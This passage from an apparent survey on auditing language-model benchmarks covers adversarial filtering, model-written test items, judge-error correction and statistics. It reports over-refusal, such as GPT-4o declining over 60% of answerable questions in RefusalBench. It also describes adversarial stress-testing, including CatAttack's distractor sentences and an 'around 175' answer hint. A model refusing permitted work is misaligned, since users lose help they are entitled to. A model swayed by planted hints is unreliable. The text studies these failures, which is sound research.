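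Filters that keep the items a model gets wrong also tend to keep mislabelled items, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) found that the items a model consistently failed to learn were often labelling errors. Suppose a pool of 10,000 items has 300 wrong labels, and a filter keeps all 300 but only 15% of the correctly labelled items. Of the 1,755 items left, 17% have wrong labels, compared with 3% before, and a perfect model would score 83%.

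A real filter would remove some mislabelled items. In a test on artificial data, AFLite removed most of the points that Le Bras and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled, probably because the cues they had planted matched the wrong labels and made those points predictable.

Filtering can also keep items with debatable labels. For example, AFLite kept the pair "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and "A man giving a speech", which is labelled neutral, although many readers would say that the first sentence implies the second. Items like this probably explain part of the ten-point drop in human accuracy.

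### AutoBencher's search for difficult topics

*AutoBencher* searches for topics on which models do badly. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 propose the topics and write the questions. They scored each set of questions on three measures:

- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separation is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. It is low when all models score alike.
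- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies predicted from existing tests. It is high when the new questions rank the models in an unexpected order.

The program looks for the topic with the highest total:

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

The factor of 10 puts the three measures on a similar scale. A topic must also be important enough, which for most subjects means that its Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views.

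In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, and a second model answers them. GPT-4 is then given the accuracy for each topic and proposes five more that should be harder. After eight rounds, the program tests all the models, picks the topic with the best total and has GPT-4 write a larger set of questions about it.

GPT-4 might answer questions this hard incorrectly, so Li and colleagues gave it help that the tested models did not get. GPT-4 wrote the history, science and economics questions from Wikipedia articles, and for maths it wrote a program to compute each answer. A run cost about $15. Crowdworkers found errors in about 5% of the items, ranging from 3% in maths and economics to 7.2% in science.

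The best model got 10.3% of existing human-written history questions wrong and 44.0% of AutoBencher's. About 6.7% of AutoBencher's history questions were faulty, which could explain at most about 15% of the model's mistakes on them. In Li and colleagues' results, AutoBencher's multilingual questions were easier than the existing ones, although they say that the improvements hold in every subject. The best model got 11.3% of AutoBencher's multilingual questions wrong, compared with 60.6% on the existing test.

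Some of the surprising rankings may be due to chance. Gemini Pro, for example, ranked about 6th on existing economics tests but 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and picking the most unusual of about 40 topics makes a chance result more likely. Researchers can check the result with the larger set of questions, provided they score the models on the new questions alone.

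A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that a question tests the intended skill. One topic was the probability of two dependent events, but both published sample questions are about independent events, such as rolling a die and then flipping a coin. The computed answers are right, but a model could give them without understanding dependence.

### RefusalBench and its catalogue of edits

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to edit answerable questions. The 176 kinds of edit fall into six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, a request for the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle. The edits come in three strengths. A weak edit should leave the question answerable, which exposes models that refuse too readily. After a medium or strong edit, the model should refuse and give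 the right reason.

The researchers started with 100 questions that came with one passage each and 100 that came with ten. Leading models had answered all of the originals correctly, so a failure on an edited version was more likely to come from the edit. Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Nova Pro) each made the edits, and all four then judged every result. An edit went into the pool only if the vote was unanimous. The final tests have 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 ten-passage items. An expert accepted 93.1% of 180 sampled single-passage items and 88.3% of 180 sampled ten-passage items.

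The unanimous vote was less demanding than it sounds, because a group of judges like this is about as strict as its strictest members. On the ten-passage items, Nova Pro approved at least 99% of each model's edits, so its vote filtered out almost nothing. It approved 99.0% of its own edits, while Claude approved only 38.0% of Nova Pro's edits. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of the others'.

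The models were worst at writing items about ambiguity and missing information. On the ten-passage set, the judges approved 72.5% of the edits meant to remove information, compared with 97.1% of those meant to add a false premise. As a result, the test has 527 false-premise items but only 208 with missing information and 14 with medium-strength ambiguity.

Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the single-passage test, refusing for the right reason on 73.0% of the unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the ten-passage test, at 47.4%. GPT-4o rarely missed an unanswerable single-passage question, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. These models are now several generations old.

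RefusalBench lowers some scores unfairly by requiring models to name the right reason for refusing. In one example, the question asks for a city's average income and the text gives only two people's salaries. RefusalBench counts this as the wrong level of detail, but "missing information" is also a sensible reply. Across the single-passage items in this category, models chose the expected reason 7.6% of the time and "missing information" 81.9% of the time.

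Editing also preserves faults in the original question. In RefusalBench's main example, the question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the given answer is 1611. That answer comes from a passage in which the company "gained a foothold" that year. Gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control, so a careful model might decline to answer even before the edit.

### Reasoning tests without human authors

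Some newer systems check solutions by running code, so they don't need a trusted answer key. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), two models take turns setting each other puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and the solver must find an input that makes it return `True`. The proposer must also supply a solution, and loses the round if that solution fails. If the proposer's solution works but the opponent can't find one, the proposer scores a point.

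A tournament between 18 models cost about $2,400, whereas Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions. The tournament's ranking correlated with that exam at 0.69 and with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at 0.84.

The models were better at solving puzzles than at creating them. Qwen3.7 Max solved 91.5% of the valid puzzles it received, but only 12.3% of its own proposals were valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve. GPT-5.4, which won the tournament, solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it received, and 60.4% of its proposals succeeded. Henniger and Poesia found that even the strongest models sometimes failed to solve their own puzzles.

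The code proves that a solution exists but not that finding it takes reasoning. A function that checks for a secret password has a valid solution that nobody could work out. The format also can't test whether a model recognises when information is insufficient, because every accepted puzzle has an answer.

Other systems from 2026 automate the whole job of building a test. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark. The agent writes tasks and a grading program, tries them on some models and revises them. The researchers then collect new answers, including some from models the agent never saw, and check whether the substitute ranks the models in the same order as the original benchmark. AutoBencher rewards a test for producing a new ranking of models, while EvalBuilder rewards it for reproducing a known ranking.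 Neither measure shows which skill the test requires. If one model is better than another at nearly everything, many unrelated tests will rank the two correctly.

*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses agents to build software engineering tests from a written specification. On average, each item takes 36 minutes and costs $0.79. The system runs each item in a fresh environment, but Bouzenia and Pradel note that items that run still need to be checked for validity.

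### When the generator lacks the tested skill

A model that writes test items can make the mistake the test is meant to detect. Suppose it has to make a question about a company's chief executive unanswerable, and it deletes her name from one passage. Another passage names the company's founder, and a third says that the founder still runs it. If the model fails to combine these two passages, it will label the question unanswerable. A tested model that combines them and gives the right name will then be marked wrong, and a weaker model that declines to answer will be marked correct.

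Having other models check a test item helps only if they make different mistakes. If four judges each miss 30% of errors, independently, all four will miss 0.8% of them. If they all miss the same errors, the figure is still 30%. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a unanimous vote can't protect against blind spots the judges share.

Errors like this may have affected RefusalBench's ten-passage test, where the models answered 57% of the questions that were supposed to lack information. But the expert rejected only about 13% of the sampled items in that category, so most of those answers were probably real failures.

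The safest remedy is to give the generator an easier task than the one the tested model faces. A generator that reads the source article, writes code to compute the answer or starts from a known solution doesn't need the full skill being tested. For items with missing information, a program could list every fact that leads to the answer and delete one that no other fact can replace. The language model would then only write the sentences.

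### Comparing the three methods

| | Search | Filtering | Writing by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label reliability | Low without human checks, since the search favours edits that change the answer | Depends on the original labels, and errors become more common | Varies: about 5% faulty items in AutoBencher, and 7% to 12% rejected in RefusalBench |
| Coverage | Narrow, limited to edits that fool the target | Loses skills the filtering model already has | Broad, but thin where the generator is weak |
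| Naturalness | Poor for lone trigger words, better for rewritten claims | As natural as the original pool | Usually fluent, though some edits are contrived |
| Dependence on the target model | Strong | Strong | Weaker if several models write and check the items |

Both search and filtering select items because a particular model fails on them, which puts that model at a disadvantage in later comparisons. AutoBencher does this to a lesser degree, since it uses one model's errors to choose topics rather than individual questions. RefusalBench kept only original items that its leading models could answer, but it did not select edits because they made those models fail.

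An auditor can combine the methods by having a language model write many candidate items from known facts and having people check the labels before any model is tested. A search or filter can then pick out the hard items without favouring wrong labels. Testing a model on a random sample of the unfiltered items as well shows how much of a low score is due to the selection. If the model gets 40% of the selected items right but 95% of the random sample, it has a real weakness that few of the candidate items expose.

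## Checking the labels, the grader and the score

A model can have the skill a test item requires and still be marked wrong. The answer key may be wrong, the grader may have misread the reply, or the model may get the same item right on most other tries. Each of these leaves a different sign, and an auditor has to rule them out before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

| What to check | Sign of a problem |
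|---|---|
| Answer key | People who have not seen the key disagree with it, or strong models all give the same "wrong" answer |
| Strength of an edit | Edits meant to be severe change the text no more than mild ones |
| Grader | It disagrees with people more often on one kind of reply, or on one model's replies |
| Number of items | The margin of error is as large as the difference between two scores |
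| Repeated runs | The model gives different answers to the same item |

### Solving the items blind

In blind solving, people who have neither written an item nor seen its answer try to solve it under the same conditions as the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used this check on a set of simple questions, many about pictures. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of the four gave the reference answer, which removed 64.

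They then reviewed the other 251 questions along with several edited versions of each, and removed 115 more because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or edits that changed the task. So nearly half of the questions that people could solve still had a fault, either in the question itself or in its edited versions, which the solvers never saw. The solvers' mistakes also rarely indicated a faulty question, since a reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers to the person.

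The solvers answered the remaining 136 questions correctly 90.8% of the time. This is probably too high as a human baseline, because the same answers were used to decide which questions to keep. Under the three-out-of-four rule, the figure could not fall below 75%.

### What agreement between labellers shows

Like the Fleiss' kappa that Atanasova and colleagues reported for SufficientFacts, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, but between only two labellers:

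kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kelly and colleagues had two language models sort 1,492 failures by cause. The models agreed on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.81, which implies that they would have agreed on only about 16% by chance. The same 84% would mean far less in a test where 90% of the items are answerable. Two labellers who each chose "answerable" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the items, so 84% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.11.

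A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because labellers, like the judges in RefusalBench, can make the same mistakes.

### Reviewing the items that strong models miss

Rechecking every item in a large test takes too long, so Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used models to find the suspicious ones. They gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

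The table shows five of the fifteen. SVAMP, like GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. The last column gives the share of the models' apparent errors that disappeared after the cleaning.

| Dataset | Questions sampled | Removed | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 48% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 77% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 77% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 91% |

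Most of the apparent model failures on the last four were therefore problems with the tests. For one unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, a crowdworker replaced "is" with "isn't" to produce "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Many of the questions removed from the three reading tests had a less obvious flaw. They were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer, so a grader would have marked some good answers wrong.

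Real failures remained after the cleaning and were easier to see. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly but then named the first event. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and three models, all now superseded, failed more than 85% of them.

This method misses a faulty item when every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because the models are marked correct and nobody inspects the item. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts of faulty questions as lower bounds. An auditor can estimate how many faulty items were missed by also checking a random sample of those that every model passed.

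### Measuring how strong an edit was

Some tests strengthen an edit in stages to find where a model starts to fail. If a language model writes the edits, they may not have the requested strength. The tested model's score might then stay level between stages 3 and 5, for example, only because those edits were about equally strong.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) labels each edit by its measured strength, so an edit requested at level 3 that measures as level 2 counts as level 2. The test starts from the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic and applies seven kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. Of 5,673 candidate edits, 4,473 passed automatic checks, such as whether the original numbers were still there.

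For five of the seven kinds, the measure is the share of the text that changed:

change = 1 − 2M / T

The score is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. Adding 100 characters to a 300-character problem gives 1 − 600/700, or about 0.14. A remark about small kiwis and an equally long remark about the weather would get the same score, although the first is much more tempting to use. Replacing "once" with "before" can reverse the order of events in a passage, yet would score close to zero. The measure can show that a generator did not follow its instructions, but not how hard an edit makes the problem.

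A drop in accuracy between levels can also come from a change in the type of question. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5. Golsefid attributes most of the drop at that level to questions with an impossible premise. These belong to the seventh kind of edit, which makes problems unanswerable and uses a different type of question at each of the five levels. At level 1, the four models recognised that information was missing 92% to 95% of the time. At level 5, three of them recognised the impossible premise only 7% or 8% of the time. Averaging all seven kinds of edit makes this look like a collapse under the strongest edits.

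Golsefid used language models to do many of the checks on the edits and to grade the replies to unanswerable problems, but did not compare the models' decisions with people's.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge that grades abstentions can make two kinds of mistake. It can overlook a real abstention, or it can count a definite answer as one. Its sensitivity is the share of real abstentions it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other replies it correctly rejects. If a model's true abstention recall is *t*, the judge will on average report

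*t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for *t*, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the reported recall is 60% and the judge is right 88% of the time on both kinds of reply. The corrected recall is (0.60 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.76, or 63%. Judge errors at this rate pull every score towards 50%. A true recall of 90% would come out as about 80%, and one of 10% as about 20%, so models look more alike than they are.

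The example assumes that both error rates are known. A single accuracy figure, such as the 88% for AbstentionBench's judge, does not establish them. If half of the replies used to check a judge were abstentions, it could reach 88% in very different ways:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected recall when the judge reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 78% | 50% |
| 88% | 88% | 63% |
| 78% | 98% | 76% |

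A grader's error rates on positive and negative cases sometimes differ in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. The model agreed with human labels on about 93% of 164 pairs, but its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%.

The rates can also differ between the models a judge grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. For each model, Fiedler calculated sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. It was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 any error in the numerator becomes about eleven times as large. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using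 the same correction for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. An auditor who compares models therefore needs human labels for replies from each model.

Those labels add their own uncertainty. Suppose the reported 60% comes from 150 unanswerable items, and the judge's two rates come from 50 human-labelled replies of each kind. Under Lee and colleagues' basic formula, the corrected 63% has a margin of about 13 points either way, compared with 8 for the uncorrected 60%.

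The correction fails altogether when the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge reports no failures, only human labels can show whether the system has none or the judge missed them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies in *Humanity's First Exam*. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the replies marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. Kelly and colleagues report no similar review of the replies that the grader accepted, so wrong answers among those may have been missed.

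### How much of a difference is chance

Even with perfect labels and grading, a score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 150 items and a score near 50%, the margin of error is 8 points either way. Two models that score 55% and 60% on such a test could easily have the same underlying ability. Abstention recall is measured only on the unanswerable items, so if they make up half of the 150, the margin is 11 points.

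The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives a perfect score a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, another standard method, avoids this. For 150 correct answers out of 150, it runs from 97.5% to 100%.

Items made from the same template or original question are not independent. If 150 items are 30 questions in five versions each, and a model gets either all five versions of a question right or all five wrong, the test is only as informative as 30 items and the margin of error is 18 points. Kelly and colleagues deal with this by bootstrapping. They redraw whole families of related questions at random many times, calculate the score each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

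Matched pairs call for a different calculation, called McNemar's test. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in their original and edited forms. On 30 pairs it goes from right to wrong, and on 12 from wrong to right, so its score falls by 9 points. The other 158 pairs say nothing about the direction of the change. If the edit had no effect, each of the 42 changed pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

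(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time, and an exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.8%, so *p* is below 0.01 either way. The same drop from 80% to 71% would give a *p* of about 0.04 if it had occurred between two unrelated sets of 200 questions.

The coin-toss reasoning fails if the auditor kept only originals that the model had answered correctly, as in SufficientFacts and RefusalBench, because no pair can then go from wrong to right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. After this selection, it would seem to lose 10 points on the edited versions even though the edits had no effect. Running the unedited originals again shows how much of the loss the edits did not cause.

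### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed questions and kept only those that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing a picture's layout. Each variant also had to make at least one of seven models fail. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed and three variants.

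Each model answered every prompt six times. If *c* of the six replies were correct, the estimated chance that four runs would all be correct is the share of all possible groups of four replies that contain no error:

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Six correct replies give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15 and three or fewer give 0. Family pass^4 is the product of the values for the four prompts. It estimates the chance that four runs on each prompt, 16 in total, would all be correct. The published score is the average over all families.

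Family pass^4 is a strict measure. A model that gets three prompts in a family right every time and the fourth right five times out of six has a single-run accuracy of 96% on that family but a family pass^4 of 33%.

| Model | Single-run accuracy | Family pass^4 | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
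| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The last three columns give family pass^4 for three of the four subjects, leaving out spatial questions. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time in single runs but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on particular prompts.

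Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why models fail these tasks, since the top models solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is very lenient, because one correct reply to any of a family's four prompts is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of prompts right on all four tries and 97.9% right on at least one. It failed the remaining 2% or so on all four tries, which looks more like inability than inconsistency. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right.

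Models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. A wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern. This family had passed a manual review, but people had solved only the seeds, so it would be useful to also have a person solve the variant without seeing the reference answer.

The results don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers chose prompts that caused failures. All the models in the table came out after the researchers finished collecting the prompts, so the prompts weren't chosen to make those particular models fail. The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. The human solvers were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds, less often than the top models in single runs, and nobody tested people on the variants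 or on repeated tries.

### Separating text failures from visual ones

A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction in a picture. Prompts with pictures make up 58% of the test, so they would have caused many of the errors even if they were no harder than text-only prompts. But they were also harder, as the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on family pass^4 for text-only families and 64% to 89% for families with pictures. The overall scores therefore understate how reliably these models handle text.

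Text scores also depended more than vision scores on how long a model could reason. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. An auditor who tested text skills at low effort would have found a weakness that mostly disappears at high effort.

Some replies counted as failures because safety filters blocked them, not because they were wrong. This happened to 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's replies and lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. In a test of abstention, a careless grader could make the opposite mistake and credit the model with noticing missing information when its reply had been blocked.

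The test provides little evidence about a model's ability to recognise insufficient information or do multi-hop reasoning. Only three of its 136 families ask about things that never happened or don't exist, and only two require multi-step deduction.

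## Whether a failure found in one model appears in others

Most models failed one spatial question in *Humanity's First Exam*. They may share a weakness, but a question that most models fail could also be hard for anyone or have a wrong answer key. To measure transfer, an auditor gives a second model the questions that the first failed, then compares its error rate on them with its error rate on unselected questions of equal difficulty.

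### Comparing items of equal difficulty

An invented example shows why difficulty matters. Models A and B take a test of 200 hard items and 800 easy ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group.

| Items | Number | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 120 | 42 |

Model B fails 42 of the 140 items that model A failed, or 30%, compared with 12% of all items. Item difficulty explains the difference. A's failures consist of 100 hard items and 40 easy ones, and B fails 40% of hard items and 5% of easy ones whether or not A failed them. B would therefore fail about 42 items in a random sample with the same mix. If B had failed 70 of A's 140 items, the extra 28 would be evidence of a shared weakness.

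A correlation between two models' errors has the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and *ρ* is their correlation. In the table, the expected overlap is 1.7% and the actual overlap is 4.2%, so *ρ* is about 0.22. All of that correlation comes from the mix of hard and easy items.

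The auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models, such as human error rates or the number of solution steps. Matching items by how often other models fail them could hide a weakness that every model has. With matched pairs of original and edited items, model B's results on the originals can also be used to control for difficulty.

### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

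The attacks by Jia and Liang transferred between models when the added sentence resembled the question, and much less when it was gibberish. Later researchers used people instead of programs to find weaknesses. For *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers read a passage and wrote a sentence that it supported, contradicted or left open, as in SNLI, trying to make a model choose the wrong label. They saw the model's answer immediately and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people checked each success, and only those that passed went into the test sets.

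The target model was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa networks, which had also trained on data from earlier rounds, in the second and third. The table shows accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
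| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, all rounds added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
| XLNet, all rounds added | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% |

BERT scores zero on these items because they were chosen for having fooled it. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, failed more than half of them, compared with 7% of SNLI. But SNLI is not a fair baseline, because its premises are picture captions, which are much shorter than the new passages. A better baseline would be RoBERTa's error rate on the sentences that workers wrote but BERT labelled correctly. Those sentences went into the training data, mostly unchecked, so that rate can't be calculated from the test sets.

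The second round gives better evidence of a shared weakness. BERT scored 28.9% on items selected against RoBERTa, about three standard errors below the chance level of about 33%. If the items were merely too hard for BERT, it would have scored near chance, so something in them misled BERT as well.

Some of the difficulty was specific to RoBERTa. In the last two rows, RoBERTa beats XLNet on SNLI and in the first round but trails it in the second and third, which workers wrote to fool RoBERTa. The gaps in those two rounds are 1.8 and 3.9 points, too small to prove much on their own.

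Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used the same approach for SQuAD-style questions. Their workers wrote separate sets against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) retested these sets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* and found that questions written against stronger models were generally harder for all the models. This could reflect shared weaknesses, but people may also simply write harder questions when trying to beat a stronger model.

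### How selection changes the ranking

Phang and colleagues ran a much larger test with AFLite, the filter that deletes items a simple classifier can predict. They used each of 18 pretrained models to filter the evaluation sets of four datasets, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. The models were fine-tuned networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and newer models have long since superseded them.

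Filtering with a stronger model lowered nearly every model's score. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When a filter used the same pretrained network as the model being tested, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already near the bottom.

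The ranking of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. One reason is that the strongest filters left all the scores on MNLI and SNLI between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank by several places. Another is that stronger filters kept more of the items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many were mislabelled, some of the drop that all the models share comes from labelling errors rather than model failures.

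They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that helped build it. To rank models, an auditor could also select an equal number of items against each one, although Phang and colleagues warn that combining filters would not solve the problem of disputed labels.

### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Searching for edits that make a reasoning model answer incorrectly is slow because every attempt produces a long reply. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched on a cheaper non-reasoning model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the successful edits on stronger models, a method they call CatAttack. They started with 2,000 maths problems and dropped 382 that DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly. For each remaining problem, GPT-4o added text before or after it and revised that text until DeepSeek V3 gave a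 wrong answer, with a limit of 20 revisions. This worked on 574 problems, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, also answered 114 of the edited versions incorrectly, a transfer rate of 20%.

Many of those 114 were not real failures. When Rajeev and colleagues checked them by hand, only about 60% had kept the original meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of that group. This leaves roughly 55, or 10% of the 574. R1 made errors on only 1.5% of a later sample of unedited problems, so some of the edits probably transferred. However, the 574 may have been harder than that sample, and the researchers don't report how R1 did on the unedited versions of the 574.

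The researchers picked three sentences from the successful edits that can follow any problem. One advises saving at least 20% of one's earnings, one says that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asks whether the answer could be around 175. They added these to 225 problems and ran each version six times. The table gives the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the usual rate.

| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175" | Any of the three |
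|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The main claim is that the sentences tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%, but this increase is not good evidence that they had any effect. The last column counts a failure if any of the three sentences led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail. If the sentences had no effect and errors were independent, a model with a 1.5% error rate would fail at least once in three tries 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation gives 8.2% for the other model, whose measured rate was 8.0%. Errors that cluster on particular problems would lower these chance figures, so the sentences may have had some effect.

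The separate columns are a fairer comparison. They range from no change to a doubling. A rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is three or four errors per run. According to the paper's abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the results that chance does not increase for R1 and increases by 24% for the other model.

The question about 175 is also not really irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. In one example, R1 answered 61 when asked for the length of a triangle's side. With the question added, it ran into contradictions in its working and settled on 175 because the problem had suggested that number. The added question is more like the false premises in Madiraju's experiments than like a fact about cats.

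*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) also tests whether edits found on a small model work on a larger one. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote 45 prompts, 15 of them reasoning problems, to make Llama 3.1 8B fail. Three models judged the replies, and a fourth settled disagreements. Every prompt eventually produced a failure. Reasoning prompts took 1.1 attempts on average, compared with 2.4 for prompts about following instructions. The judges were unanimous on all the reasoning prompts.

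Khandelwal then gave 15 of the successful prompts to Llama 3.3 70B and reports that "a substantial fraction" still worked. This is a preliminary impression from reading the replies, and Khandelwal gives no rate and no separate figure for reasoning. Khandelwal also gives no comparison with the unedited prompts, some of which were already hard to satisfy. One asks for a summary in exactly three sentences that also includes a detailed explanation. Llama 3.3 70B had written many of the attacks and was one of the judges, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the attacks transfer to an unrelated model.

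### Whether mastering a task makes a model robust

If models become less sensitive to edits as they improve, a failure that transfers today may disappear from the next generation. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. Each item came in 24 versions, which combined:

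- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four worked examples
- normal text, altered spaces, or random characters at both ends
- two temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary

A model counted as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions, whether or not that answer was correct.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, models were 95% to 97% accurate and robust on 81% to 94% of items. Both figures were lower on harder datasets. An existing collection of ten table-reading tests showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.91. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on whether a model has mastered the task, and that researchers may need to spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

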